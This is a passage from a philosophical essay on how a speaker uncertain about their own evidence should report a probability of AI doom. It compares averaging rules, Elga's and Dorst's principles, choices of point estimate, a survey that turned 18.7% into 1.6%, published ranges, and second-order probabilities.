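Each round of averaging brings the five rows closer together, and they converge to 214/13%, the same number that the rule for credences requires. A speaker who averages once has a defensible number but needs a reason to stop there, because being unsure is equally a reason to average again.

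### Elga's repair

Elga blames the failure of Rational Reflection on the extra information you get by learning which candidate is correct. Suppose you defer to a weather expert and then learn that many people will carry umbrellas tomorrow. You shouldn't adopt the probability of rain that the expert had before getting this news. You should adopt the expert's probability of rain *given* the umbrellas. Similarly, if you learn that a function *π* is the correct one, you should adopt its probabilities given that *π* is correct. Elga calls this *New Rational Reflection* (*New Reflection* for short):

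$$P(q\mid \pi \text{ is correct})=\pi(q\mid \pi \text{ is correct})$$

In the chart model, learning that the 2% candidate is correct reveals that the result is 2, so doom is then 1% likely. For the 10% candidate the corresponding figure is 4%, and for the 30% candidate it is 25%. The average of these figures is

$$\frac{1\%+4\%+25\%}{3}=10\%$$

which is exactly what the evidence supports. The original rule gave 14% because it used 2%, 10% and 30%, which are too high by 1, 6 and 5 points. These errors add up to 12 points, and a third of that is the 4-point gap.

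New Reflection doesn't help the speaker find the 10%, since they would need to know which candidates to average, and that again depends on the result. But it does explain why the speaker can safely take a plain average if learning that a candidate is correct would lead them to adopt that candidate's value.

In Elga's example, Pangloss is 99% confident that some peace talks will succeed, but thinks the right figure could equally well be 66%. If he learned that 66% was right, he should move to about 66%, because he would learn how to read his evidence but nothing else about the talks. His 99% is therefore too high. Someone looking at an unmarked clock can also be 99% confident of roughly what time it shows and think the right figure might be 66%. But 66% is right only if the hand is in certain positions, so the viewer would learn something about the time from finding out that it was right.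 Until then, the viewer can reasonably stay at 99%.

Doubts about doom can be of either kind. Suppose the speaker with candidates of 5% and 40% knows what their evidence is but isn't sure which prior is correct. If they learned that the correct prior is the one that gives 40%, they would learn how to weigh evidence but presumably nothing new about AI, so they should then be 40% confident of doom. By the law of total probability, their credence before learning this should be 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 40% = 19%. This is a good case for averaging, even if the rule fails for some propositions. The same reasoning supports Amy's 50% confidence that her package has arrived.

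Doubt about what your evidence is works differently, because what you know depends on what the world is like. Suppose a reader of METR's redacted assessment doesn't know that Anthropic's progress has sped up. Their evidence supports doom to degree 10%, but would support it to degree 30% if they did know. They can't tell whether they know, and the probability on their evidence that they do is 1/4. Averaging gives 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 10% = 15%. But the 10% already allows for the possibility that progress has sped up, so averaging it with 30% counts part of that possibility twice. If the reader learned that they didn't know, their confidence in doom should fall to about 3.3%. Using 3.3% in place of 10% in the average gives 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 3.3%, which is 10% again.

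### Is New Reflection too strong?

Lasonen-Aarnio's *New Rational Reflection and Internalism about Rationality* (2015) argues that New Reflection faces counterexamples, and at the least puts substantial and controversial limits on the situations people can be in. Doubt about the prior seems to be a case in point. Suppose the correct prior gives 5%, but on the speaker's evidence it assigns only a 60% probability to its being the correct one. Suppose also that learning which prior is correct would tell the speaker nothing else about doom. The evidential probability of doom is then 5%, but New Reflection requires it to be 19%.

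Someone who accepts New Reflection has to say that this situation is impossible, because a correct prior would already account for the possibility that it is incorrect, and would itself have given 19%. It seems a lot to demand that the correct standards for weighing evidence about AI also include the correct amount of doubt about those standards. Lasonen-Aarnio also objects that such principles allow for some kinds of uncertainty about rationality but not others. For example, a speaker could reasonably doubt New Reflection, and the principle makes no allowance for that.

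The speaker in this example can still publish 19% as a credence. But they can't use New Reflection to show that 19% is also the evidential probability unless they assume that the correct prior divides probability among the possibilities as they do.

### Trust

Dorst has the opposite complaint, that New Reflection allows too much. He imagines two sycophants, Sybil and Phan, who have the same evidence. Exactly one of them is rational, and each is 90% confident that the other is. New Reflection permits this because each of them would become certain of being the rational one on learning that they were. But then whichever of them is rational, the evidence makes it 90% probable that the other one is. If you learned that the evidence strongly supported Sybil's being rational, you could infer that she wasn't.

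Dorst's principle of Trust rules out cases like this by requiring that what the evidence supports is likely to be true. Its simplest form is

$$P\big(q\mid P(q)\ge t\big)\ge t$$

and the full principle requires the same thing after you add any further information. Unlike Rational Reflection, it concerns learning that the evidence supports *q* to *at least* some degree, which gives away less than an exact figure does.

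The chart model violates Trust. Suppose the speaker at result 3 learns that the evidence supports doom to degree 30% or more. Only results 4 and 5 fit, and the speaker's evidence already excludes 5, so the result must be 4, and doom is only 25% likely. Somebody who learned the same thing without having seen the chart would still consider both results possible, and should become 43% confident of doom.

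When Trust fails, following the evidence can lead to losses. Suppose a safeguard costs 27 units, and is worth 100 units if doom is coming and nothing otherwise. It's worth buying only if the probability of doom is above 27%. The speaker at result 3 is, say, 10% confident of doom, so they shouldn't buy it. They could instead leave the decision to an adviser who knows exactly what their evidence supports. The adviser would buy the safeguard only at result 4, where the evidence supports 30%. But doom is only 25% likely at result 4, so the purchase would lose 2 units on average. The speaker should expect to do better by not buying the safeguard than by letting the adviser follow the evidence.

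By the Brier score, this is not very bad. If the speaker reports 10% whatever happens, they should expect a penalty of 0.09. If the adviser reports whatever the evidence supports, the expected penalty is lower, at about 0.081. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (Molinari 2023) gives a new proof of a theorem by Dorst and colleagues that explains how both results can be true. The theorem concerns *Total Trust*, a version of the principle that covers estimates of any quantity. You totally trust an expert if and only if you expect the expert to be at least as accurate as you are by every reasonable scoring rule. A scoring rule is reasonable in this sense if you always expect your own opinion to score better than any other fixed opinion. The speaker at result 3 doesn't totally trust the evidence about doom, so by some reasonable scoring rule they must expect the evidence to be less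 accurate than their own opinion.

This theorem is the best argument for Trust, since it would be odd to regard evidence as a guide while expecting to be more accurate without it. But Trust doesn't justify the averaging rule, because averaging gives the wrong answer in the example of the good or bad argument, which satisfies Trust. So someone who rejects the chart model as impossible still has no reason to think that the expected evidential probability is the evidential probability.

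Trust may also be too strong. Dorst mentions "double bad cases", which Williamson and Nilanjan Das have described. We can build one from the earlier example of a forged test result. Suppose a reader has two reports, each either genuine or a perfect forgery, and all four combinations are equally likely beforehand. The reader knows that a genuine report is genuine but can't tell whether a forged one is. The evidential probability that both are genuine is then 100% if both are, 50% if exactly one is, and 25% if neither is.

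Now suppose that both reports are forgeries, and the reader is falsely told, and believes, that the evidence makes it at least 50% likely that both are genuine. This information rules out only the possibility of two forgeries. Three equally likely combinations remain, and both reports are genuine in just one of them. The reader should therefore be 33% confident that both are genuine, but Trust requires at least 50%.

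Dorst replies that Trust allows cases with this structure and only restricts the probabilities. His modified example satisfies Trust, but its probabilities can't all come from conditioning a single prior on the different bodies of evidence. In the two-report case, no single prior that gives some probability to all four combinations can satisfy Trust. Anyone who accepts both E=K and the usual formula for evidential probability therefore has to reject either Trust or the description of the two readers. That description seems ordinary, because people who follow AI risk rely on dozens of reports and can fail to know that one is genuine without being able to tell that they don't know it.

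### Does anything need repairing?

According to Christensen, Williamson thinks the unmarked clock shows that knowing something is largely independent of how probable it is that one knows it, and he doesn't treat the example as a puzzle. On this view, a speaker can rightly be 10% confident of doom while expecting the evidence to support 14%, and needn't change either number.

Hawthorne, Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio (2021), in *The Rationality of Epistemic Akrasia*, defend a related claim about outright belief, that *epistemic akrasia* can be innocent. You are epistemically akratic if you believe something that you also believe it's irrational to believe, or if you don't believe something that you think rationality requires you to believe. In one of their cases, you are 79% confident that the Yankees will reach the World Series, and you know that this is the right confidence. You think that 75%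 is enough for belief, but the true threshold is 80%. So you think you ought to believe that the Yankees will get there, but you don't. Your only mistake is about how much confidence the word "belief" requires. In another case, an eminent philosopher whom you reasonably trust tells you that knowledge is unachievable. You think that a belief is rational only if you have reasons for it, and that only things you know can be reasons. So you conclude that none of your beliefs are rational, but you carry on believing ordinary things.

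These cases are convincing, and they count against any principle that claims to cover every doubt about rationality. But such doubts can still matter. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s entry on higher-order evidence describes an argument by Horowitz that shows why. A pilot, Aisha, knows that lack of oxygen might be impairing her reasoning. If it is rational for her to stay confident in her fuel calculation anyway, the same is true of the next calculation, and the one after. Since she believes each conclusion, she can count them all as correct and infer from this record that she was never impaired. That inference would be absurd, so her doubts must affect her confidence somehow, even if averaging isn't the right way to do it.

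Christensen considers a third possibility, that some people can't avoid violating one ideal of rationality or another. Elga objects that this doesn't tell the person looking at the clock what to believe. The objection applies even more strongly to someone who has to give a journalist a number.

A speaker who publishes "Doom is 10% likely, though I expect that my evidence supports 14%" sounds as if they are admitting to being irrational. Hawthorne and colleagues point out that a claim that sounds wrong to assert may still be rational to believe, because the standards for assertion may be stricter. If they are right, a speaker could reasonably believe both halves of the statement, but would still owe the audience an explanation if they published only one of the numbers.

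### Can a speaker always follow the rule?

A speaker who can't tell what the evidence supports may also be unable to tell what the average is. This is a problem for anyone who defends averaging as a rule that uncertain speakers can follow when "publish what the evidence supports" is no use to them. The speaker at result 3 is in this position. The five rows of the table agree only in the limit, so the speaker can't be sure which number the rule requires until then, when the number no longer depends on the chart.

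Williamson's *Why epistemology cannot be operationalized* explains why no cleverer rule would do better. Operationalizing epistemology would mean finding rules for belief such that we are always in a position to know whether we are complying with them. But if people can gradually stop complying with a rule, the argument about the woman who feels cold applies to compliance too. At some point they are still complying but can't know it. Only trivial rules, such as "Always say 18.4%", avoid this problem.

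The rule for credences concerns only whether a speaker's opinions fit together, but Hawthorne and colleagues also doubt that people can always tell whether they do. They note that attempts to explain what is specially bad about incoherence often assume that people can always detect it, but anti-luminosity arguments apply to beliefs as much as to feelings. A speaker whose credence in doom is slowly rising may not notice when it stops matching the average.

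So we shouldn't reject a rule just because speakers can't always tell whether they are following it. That objection would count equally against averaging, New Reflection and "publish what the evidence supports". A rule can still be useful if people can follow it fairly well in ordinary cases, and they can follow averaging fairly well when their doubt is mostly about the prior. The speaker torn between 5% and 40% can easily work out 19%. The reader of the redacted assessment can do the arithmetic just as easily, but it doesn't settle whether they should start from 10% or 30%.

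## Which single number is the best estimate?

A speaker who can't tell which candidate is right could average them, average them on a different scale, or publish the middle or most probable one, and call any of these their "best estimate". Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, quotes a complaint by Engelberg and colleagues that forecasters are often asked for a "best prediction" without being told what "best" means, so some report a mean and others a median or a mode (the most probable value). A journalist who asks for a best guess at p(doom) leaves the same choice to the speaker.

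### What each average minimises

The mean minimises the expected squared error, and the median minimises the expected absolute error. The speaker who glimpsed result 3 on the unlabelled chart has three equally probable candidates, 2%, 10% and 30%, with a mean of 14% and a median of 10%. The error is the distance in percentage points between the published number and the correct candidate. Publishing 14% gives an expected squared error of (12² + 4² + 16²)/3, or about 139, compared with about 155 for 10%. The expected absolute error is about 10.7 for 14% and 9.3 for 10%.

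The mode is the candidate most likely to be right. These three candidates have no single mode, but the speaker torn between 5% (with weight 0.6) and 40% (with weight 0.4) has a mode of 5%, and should publish it if every miss is equally bad. Giving every miss the same penalty stops working when the candidates form a continuous range, because then each exact value has zero probability of being right. *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (Dearborn and Frongillo, 2018) shows that no other scoring function works in general, even indirectly, so we can't design a penalty that always gives speakers a reason to report their most probable value honestly.

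The mean also depends on the scale. As odds, the three candidates are 1 to 49, 1 to 9 and 3 to 7. Their *geometric mean* (the cube root of their product) is about 0.099, which is a probability of 9.0%. This is the same as averaging the log odds, so it minimises the squared error on a log-odds scale, where going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as from 20% to 34%. In the "1 in *X*" format from the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment, the candidates are 1 in 50, 1 in 10 and 1 in 3⅓. The average *X* is about 21, which is a probability of 4.7%. The median is 10% on all these scales, because changing the scale doesn't change which candidate is in the middle.

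Two other penalties that Gneiting discusses produce even more extreme answers:

| Penalty for missing the right candidate | Best number to publish |
|---|---|
| Square of the miss | 14% |
| Size of the miss | 10% |
| Square of the miss in log odds | 9.0% |
| Miss as a share of the correct value | 2% |
| Miss as a share of the published value | 30% |

Businesses often judge their forecasts by the miss as a share of the correct value, so the 2% isn't just a curiosity.

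Gneiting shows the danger with a simulation in which three forecasters predict the value of a volatile asset 100,000 times. A statistician knows how the values arise and always forecasts the true mean. An optimist always says 5 and a pessimist always says 0.05, whatever the data. The pessimist narrowly beats the statistician on absolute error, and the optimist wins when error is measured as a share of the forecast. Gneiting concludes that anyone who wants a single number should announce the penalty for error in advance or ask for a particular statistic, such as the mean.

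Nobody will ever reveal the correct evidential probability of doom, so a speaker can only be scored against what happens. The best report again depends on the penalty. With the Brier score, a speaker who is 10% confident of doom minimizes their expected penalty by reporting 10%. But if the penalty is the distance between the report *r* and the outcome (1 for doom, 0 otherwise), their expected penalty is 0.1(1 − *r*) + 0.9*r* = 0.1 + 0.8*r*, which is lowest when *r* is zero. Under this second penalty, Huang's zero is the best report for anyone who thinks doom is less likely than not.

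### Two distributions that look alike

Speakers need to know what they are averaging before they choose an average. At result 3, the speaker's evidence leaves open results 2, 3 and 4, each of which has two percentages.

| Result left open | Probability of doom given that result | What the speaker's evidence would support if that were the result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 2% |
| 3 | 4% | 10% |
| 4 | 25% | 30% |
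| **Mean** | 10% | 14% |
| **Median** | 4% | 10% |
| **Geometric mean of odds** | 4.9% | 9.0% |

The values 1%, 4% and 25% belong to a distribution over hypotheses about the world. Exactly one of these hypotheses is true, so by the law of total probability the mean must equal the evidential probability, here 10%. Other averages need not equal it. A speaker who published the median, 4%, would ignore most of the danger at result 4.

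The values 2%, 10% and 30% come from a distribution over candidate evidential probabilities. Each is already an average, and Samet's theorem implies that the mean of such values can't always be right if there is any higher-order uncertainty.

The two distributions look much the same when drawn as bar charts with "probability of doom" along the bottom. Elga's New Reflection gives a test for telling them apart, which is whether a speaker who learns that a bar is the right one should adopt its value. The speaker should do so for the 25% bar in the first chart, but not for the 30% bar in the second.

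Dorst (2018), in *Higher-Order Uncertainty*, uses his confidence in the paper's own thesis as an example. He is confident because he has good arguments for it, but he has often been too confident of his theses in the past. In his toy model, the evidence supports the thesis to degree 70%. On the same evidence, there is a 75% probability that 70% is the right confidence and a 25% probability that 60% is. The weighted average of these candidates is 67.5%. In the model, he should become 80% confident of the thesis if he learns that 70% was right, and 40% confident if he learns that 60% was. The weighted average of those two values must be 70%, and it is: 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%.

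The median of the candidates does well in the chart model, where it equals the evidential probability at results 2, 3 and 4 simply because the actual result is in the middle of the ones left open. But it fails for the reader who has two forged reports and can't tell they are forged. That reader's candidates for the probability that both reports are genuine are 100%, 50% and 25%, with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼. The median and mode are 50% and the mean is 56%, but the evidence supports only 25%.

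### Harriet and the cosmologist

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum about whether it makes sense to have probabilities of probabilities starts with a coin. The coin's bias, meaning its chance of landing heads, is unknown, and every value from 0% to 100% is equally likely at first. Bob's coin then lands heads three times. The mean of the possible biases is now 80%, the median is 84%, and the most probable bias is 100%. The probability that the next toss lands heads is 80%. The bias is a fact about the coin, so this is a distribution over hypotheses about the world, and only the mean gives the right probability for the next toss.

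The post then imagines Harriet, who can't decide between three models of AI. She gives 5% to a model in which doom is almost certain, 70% to one in which it has a 1% chance, and 25% to one in which its chance is about one in a trillion. Her mean is

$$0.05\times 100\%+0.70\times 1\%+0.25\times 0.0000000001\%\approx 5.7\%$$

Harriet should publish her mean, 5.7%, rather than her median or mode, which are both 1%. Her models are hypotheses about the world, and if she learned that the first was true, she should become almost certain of doom. Publishing 1% would leave out her 5% chance that doom is nearly inevitable.

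Harriet could also have the other kind of doubt. She might be unable to tell whether her evidence gives the first model 5%, or gives it 1% and the other four percentage points to the second model. The evidential probability of doom would then be either 5.7% or about 1.7%. Each figure is the correct mean of a distribution over the world, but the mean of the two figures need not be correct.

A journalist asks the post's other character, a cosmologist, how likely it is that our universe is a simulation whose makers will shut it down. He says he doesn't know. When the journalist insists on numbers, he gives a 1% chance to the probability being between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10⁻⁹⁹, 1% to the next tenfold band, and so on up to 1% for the band between 10% and 100%. His median is 10⁻⁵⁰, but the journalist calculates the mean and reports that a renowned cosmologist predicts a 1 in 230 chance of shutdown. About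 nine tenths of that figure comes from the top band. When the cosmologist complains, the journalist replies that the cosmologist gave a 1% chance to living in "Danger-world".

But the cosmologist never described a Danger-world or said what the universe would have to be like for 10⁻⁶⁰ to be right rather than 10⁻⁷⁰. His bands seem to be candidates for how strongly the evidence supports a shutdown, but the journalist treated them as hypotheses about the universe. So 1 in 230 needn't be the evidential probability.

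The mean could still be the cosmologist's credence. If he is unsure only which prior is right, he should become 30% confident of a shutdown on learning that his evidence supports 30%. Then a sincere 1% on the top band commits him to a credence of at least 1% × 10% = 0.1%, and the journalist is right that 10⁻⁵⁰ misrepresents him. His better defence is that the 1% wasn't sincere, because he spread his weights evenly only when the journalist made him fill in numbers. The mean would have been 4.3% if he had spread them evenly down to 10⁻¹⁰, and 0.043% if he had gone down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. It's hard to believe that his opinion about the universe depends so heavily on where he stopped.

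### A survey that turned 18.7% into 1.6%

In 2022 the Future Fund, a grantmaker, held a contest for essays that might change its estimates of AI risk. One entry argued that nearly everyone had overestimated the risk by averaging estimates badly. It used Joe Carlsmith's model of AI catastrophe, in which six conditions must all hold, including that aligning AI is hard and that people fail to contain a misaligned system. The entrant asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk for the probability of each condition, given the ones before it. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% risk of catastrophe.

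The entrant then created 5,000 artificial forecasts. For each forecast, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers. A single very low answer makes the product tiny, and no high answer can make up for it, because probabilities can't exceed 100%. About half of the products were below 3%. Their ordinary mean was 9.65%, but the entrant used the geometric mean of the odds, 1.6%, as the headline figure and concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

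Commenters objected to the 1.6%. The entrant's own figures gave a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk is above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 35%, or about 2.7%, to the overall risk, so it can't be 1.6%. Another commenter gave an example with two coins. One is fair, and the other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability. The chance that both land heads is either 1% or 49%. Anyone betting on two heads should use the mean, 25%, not the geometric mean of the odds, which is 9.0%.

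This objection is decisive if the 5,000 products are a distribution over worlds. The entrant defended that reading with the example of a house that Smith, a terrible electrician, may have wired. The house has a 50% chance of catching fire each year if Smith wired it and a 1% chance otherwise. Whether Smith wired it is a fact about the house that the owner can investigate.

The survey has nothing that corresponds to Smith. One commenter imagined two respondents who both put the chance of survival at 50%. The first thinks that something like a coin toss in 2040 will decide whether we survive. The second thinks that alignment is either easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or hard, with a 1% chance, and can't tell which. They have very different distributions over worlds, but they give the survey the same answer. So the differences between answers mostly reflect how far people disagree about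 what the evidence supports. The products are therefore more like candidate evidential probabilities, and they don't show that we probably live in a low-risk world. The ordinary mean of 9.65% isn't guaranteed to be right either.

Mixing different people's answers also lowered the result. Suppose Aida gives each of the six steps 10% and Bjorn gives each 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, and the average is 47%. If a computer instead picks one of them at random for every step, the overall estimates average only 2.6%. In the real survey, the mean was 17.3% when each person's answers stayed together. The headline figure was also sensitive to extreme answers. Removing the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question raised it from 1.6% to around 7%.

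### Averaging odds

People who combine forecasts often recommend the geometric mean of the odds. A forum post, *Average probabilities, not log odds*, argues against it. If one expert says 1% and another says 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%. The post's main objection is that probabilities averaged this way may not sum to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of the odds gives each outcome 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. The post recommends ordinary averaging when one model is roughly right and you don't know which, as in Harriet's case.

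Commenters reply that averaging log odds works better in practice, including on questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. One commenter simulated experts who all watch the same evidence accumulate but stop at different times. Those who watch longest know the most and tend to give the most extreme forecasts. Averaging log odds gives extreme forecasts more influence, so it beats ordinary averaging in this simulation.

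That is a good reason to average odds when combining forecasts from people who have different information. It doesn't help a speaker choose between candidates, because the 2% candidate doesn't come from someone who has seen more evidence than the speaker. Even for experts, no average is always right. In another of the post's examples, two experts start at 50%, find independent evidence, and each move to 25%. Combining their evidence gives 10%. If they had started at 10% and each moved up to 25%, combining their evidence would give 50%. Every average of 25% and 25% is 25%, so anyone combining two published p(doom)s needs to know where the speakers started.

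### When the speaker knows that the mean is wrong

An average of probabilities can be the right level of confidence, even though an average can be useless for other purposes. The contest entry jokes that the average person has slightly fewer than two legs, so a shop won't sell any trousers cut for the average customer. But if a fair coin has decided whether extinction has a 3% or a 33% chance, and we haven't seen the result, we should be exactly 18% confident of extinction, although the objective chance is certainly not 18%.

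A number is harder to defend when it seems to break the rules of reasoning. Amy, waiting for her package, is 50% confident although she knows that a perfect reasoner with her evidence would be at 0 or 100%. In *Rational Illogicality*, Robert Williams defends people in this position with an example about logic. Let *L* be the sentence "*L* is not true." Ada thinks the paradox shows that "*L* or not-*L*" isn't a truth of logic, and she rejects it completely. Beth thinks it is one and is certain of it. You find both arguments good, think either Ada or Beth must be right, and settle on 50%. Both tell you that rationality requires either 0 or 100%, so you seem irrational by your own standards.

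Williams replies that Ada and Beth have confused two kinds of "ought". If Valentin is in either the kitchen or the garden, then in one sense you ought to be confident of whichever is true. You can be 50% confident in each, and know that this fails the standard, without being irrational, because rationality guides you when you don't know the facts. He thinks logical truths set the same kind of standard as the truth about where Valentin is.

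Williams proposes a rule, *doxastic probabilism*, in place of logic. It requires your credences to be a weighted average over the possibilities you leave open, even if some of them are logically impossible. If you break the rule, some other set of credences is closer to the truth in every possibility you leave open. Your 50% satisfies the rule because you leave open both Ada's view and Beth's.

The rule still has consequences for people who are unsure about logic. Williams describes Sally, who is 80% confident that a common form of argument is valid. She is certain of the premises of one such argument, but only 50% confident of its conclusion. Williams says this is irrational because her confidence in the conclusion should be at least 80%. By the same reasoning, someone who is certain of every premise in an argument for doom and 80% confident that the argument is valid should publish a p(doom)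 of at least 80%.

In effect, Williams treats doubts about logic as doubts about the world. "The package's number ends in 1" becomes one more hypothesis, and if Amy learned it was true, she would adopt the corresponding value. This justifies using the mean as a credence when the speaker's doubt is about logic, even if they know the mean isn't what their evidence strictly supports.

It doesn't justify the 14% at result 3, where the speaker leaves open only results 2, 3 and 4. Weighting these equally gives 10%, while the average that gives 14% also includes results 1 and 5. The speaker may be unable to tell that their evidence excludes results 1 and 5, but Williams accepts that people can break his rule without being able to notice. He says that someone whose credences don't fit together can't make proper use of the usual tools for dealing with uncertainty, whether or not they realise it.

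## Should the speaker publish a range or a distribution?

The speaker who glimpsed result 3 on the unlabelled chart could publish a range, "2–30%", or list the candidates 2%, 10% and 30% with a weight of 1/3 each, instead of choosing between 10% and 14%. Either would show readers how much the speaker doubts the number, which a single figure can't do. But people use ranges to mean quite different things.

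### What "2–30%" can mean

The speaker may mean that the evidence supports doom to some degree between 2% and 30%, and that they can't rule out either end. If the evidence supports 43%, the speaker is wrong.

Other speakers publish a range that leaves out the probabilities they find unlikely. Suppose someone gives weights of 0.3 each to 2%, 10% and 30%, and 0.05 each to 1% and 60%. The range "2–30%" then covers 90% of their second-order distribution, which is the set of weights they give to the possible probabilities of doom. If the evidence supports 60%, this person isn't wrong, since they gave that value a 1 in 20 chance. But a reader who takes 30% as the upper limit won't know that they considered 60% possible.

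A range such as "2–30%" can also describe the speaker's own confidence. Some philosophers think people can have an *imprecise credence*, a state of confidence that no single number captures. This differs from being unsure which number is right.

The range may instead cover the views the speaker finds reasonable, like Karnofsky's 10–90%. A speaker who means this could move their own estimate from 5% to 25% overnight without changing the range.

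### Asserting only what one knows

In 1996, and again in *Knowledge and Its Limits*, Williamson defended the *knowledge norm of assertion*, that you should assert something only if you know it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* quotes his comparison of asserting what you don't know to giving a command without the authority to. Just as someone who can't back up a claim can weaken it by adding "probably", a speaker who can't back up an exact number can give a range instead.

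In the five-result model, the speaker always knows the actual result to within one step, and knows what the evidence would support at each result. So they also know that the evidential probability lies within certain limits:

| Actual result | Evidential probability of doom | Narrowest range in which the speaker knows it to lie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1–2% |
| 2 | 2% | 1–10% |
| 3 | 10% | 2–30% |
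| 4 | 30% | 10–43% |
| 5 | 43% | 30–43% |

At result 3, the norm lets the speaker say that the evidence supports doom to a degree between 2% and 30%, but not "10%", because they don't know that the result is 3. Requiring speakers only to believe what they assert, as some philosophers do, hardly helps here, since the speaker's evidence makes it only 1/3 probable that 10% is the right figure.

The norm also rules out publishing the distribution as a claim about the evidence. The weights are 1/3 each on 2%, 10% and 30% only if the result is 3. If it were 2, they would be on 1%, 2% and 10%. The speaker doesn't know what the result is, so they can assert the range but not the weights, even though the weights are more informative and happen to be correct.

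A range also has an advantage over an exact figure. Suppose someone who knows the set-up but hasn't seen the chart learns only that the evidential probability is between 2% and 30%. That leaves results 2, 3 and 4, so they should be (1 + 4 + 25)/3 = 10% confident of doom, which is what the speaker's evidence supports. Hearing "exactly 10%" would have moved them to 4%, as we saw earlier. The range works better because it gives the listener the same information that the glimpse gave the speaker.

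This works only if all the listener learns is that the range is true. Each row of the table has a different range, so a listener who learned that 2–30% was the narrowest range the speaker knew to be true would infer result 3 and move to 4% after all.

### Knowing that one knows the range

The speaker at result 3 doesn't know that they know the result is 2, 3 or 4, so they also don't know that they know the correct probability is in the 2–30% range. On their evidence, the probability that they know this is 1/3, no higher than the probability that 10% is correct.

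To be safe, the speaker could publish only what they know that they know. At result 3, that is a range of 1–43%, which anyone could have given before looking at the chart.

On a longer chart, the range widens more slowly relative to the chart's length. Suppose there are 101 possible results and the bar is at 51. The speaker knows that the bar is between 50 and 52, and knows that they know it is between 49 and 53. Each further layer of "knows that they know" adds one step on either side, so by the fiftieth layer the range covers the whole chart. If a speaker widens the range whenever they can't tell whether they know it, they will eventually publish one that excludes no result.

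Speakers can stop widening their range once they know what they assert, because the norm doesn't also require them to know that they know it. They may break the norm without noticing, but that is true of any nontrivial rule. Adding one step on either side may still be a sensible precaution when it loses little information, as on the chart with 101 results, but with only five results it loses all of it. Evidence about doom seems more like the five-result chart, since speakers who widen their range even a little soon reach figures that nobody disputes.

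### Do second-order probabilities add anything?

A speaker who publishes a distribution is giving probabilities of probabilities. Some researchers think these are never needed. Kyburg (2013), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, a paper that dates from 1987, starts from an equation that should look familiar:

$$P(h)=\sum_i w_i\,P_i(h)$$

Here *P*₁, *P*₂, … are the probability functions that might be correct, and each *w*ᵢ is the second-order probability that *P*ᵢ is correct. Kyburg argues that a cunning bettor could exploit anyone who violated this equation. If it holds, the expected value of any action depends only on the products *w*ᵢ*P*ᵢ(*h*), which form an ordinary joint distribution over pairs of a candidate function and an outcome. Kyburg therefore concludes that second-order probabilities add nothing conceptually, though they may sometimes make a calculation easier.

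In Kyburg's example, you are betting on the tenth roll of a die that may be loaded. Each candidate function describes one way it could be loaded, and your bet depends only on your overall probability for that roll. Someone who is sure the die is fair may therefore place the same bet as someone who suspects it is loaded but has no idea in which direction.

These two people still differ in an obvious way, and *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (Pearl, 2013) explains the difference without second-order probabilities. Pearl compares an ordinary coin with one made in a crooked gambler's basement. You might think the gambler's coin has an 80% chance of being fair, a 10% chance of being loaded to land heads 60% of the time, and a 10% chance of being loaded to land heads 40% of the time. Heads is then 50% likely for both coins, but you know you could easily learn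 something about the gambler's coin that would move you to 40% or 60%. Following the statistician Bruno de Finetti, Pearl calls such possibilities *contingencies*, and says that being unsure of a probability just means being aware of contingencies that are fairly likely and would change it a lot.

Pearl's longer example is about a football team whose chance of winning depends on whether its star player is suspended, whether the field is dry, and whether the players get a bonus. Across the combinations of these conditions, the team's chance ranges from 40% to 70%, with a mean of 53% and a standard deviation of 7.8 points. If you learn that the star will play and that rain is likely, the mean rises to about 56% and the standard deviation falls to 6.3 points. The model that gives the 53% also gives the spread, so you don't have to estimate it separately. Pearl concludes that even Kyburg's joint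 distribution over probability functions is unnecessary.

Kyburg's argument fails when speakers can't tell what their evidence is, because his equation is the averaging rule, which doesn't hold in that case. At result 3, the evidential probability is 10% but the average of the candidates is 14%. Samet's theorem shows that some mismatch like this is unavoidable.

A bettor couldn't exploit the speaker by selling them tickets that pay $1 in the event of doom and buying the tickets back for 10 cents. To profit, he would have to charge 2 cents if the 2% candidate is correct, 10 cents if the 10% candidate is, and 30 cents if the 30% candidate is, for an average of 14 cents. The speaker wouldn't agree to these prices. The 30% candidate is correct only if the result is 4, when doom is 25% likely, so in that case they would pay 25 cents. They would pay 1 cent and 4 cents in the other two cases, so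 the average is 10 cents and the bettor makes nothing.

Pearl's point still holds in a limited form. In the model, "the evidence supports 10%" means the same as "the result is 3", so one ordinary prior over results and doom contains all the information about the candidates, and no special notation is needed. But a newspaper reader who sees "10%" doesn't have that prior and needs another way to learn about the speaker's doubt.

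Pearl's approach suggests that speakers should publish their contingencies. At result 3, the contingencies are the three results still open, which give doom probabilities of 1%, 4% and 25%. The speaker could therefore honestly report another range, "1–25%", which describes doubt about the world rather than about what the evidence supports.

Such a range means little without the list of contingencies. De Finetti warned that a clever choice of contingencies can produce any spread you like. The earlier speaker thought it 30% likely that nobody can align a superintelligent system with present methods, and so was 28.4% confident of doom. Their range is 2–90% if the contingency is whether alignment is possible, might be 27–30% if it is who wins the next election, and is 0–100% if it is doom itself. Pearl excludes the last kind by not counting an event's consequences as contingencies. For example,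 a bell that rings whenever a coin lands heads would tell you how it landed, but learning that the bell exists doesn't make you less sure that heads is 50% likely. His rule still leaves many possible lists, and he accepts that people's sense of confidence can change with the assumptions they choose to spell out.

### Imprecise credences

The philosopher James Joyce defended a different reason to publish a range in 2005 and 2010. On his view, some evidence is too thin or too mixed to justify any exact credence, so a rational person's credence is itself a range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* groups this model with others because they all depart from orthodox probability theory. Statisticians, psychologists and economists also use models of this kind.

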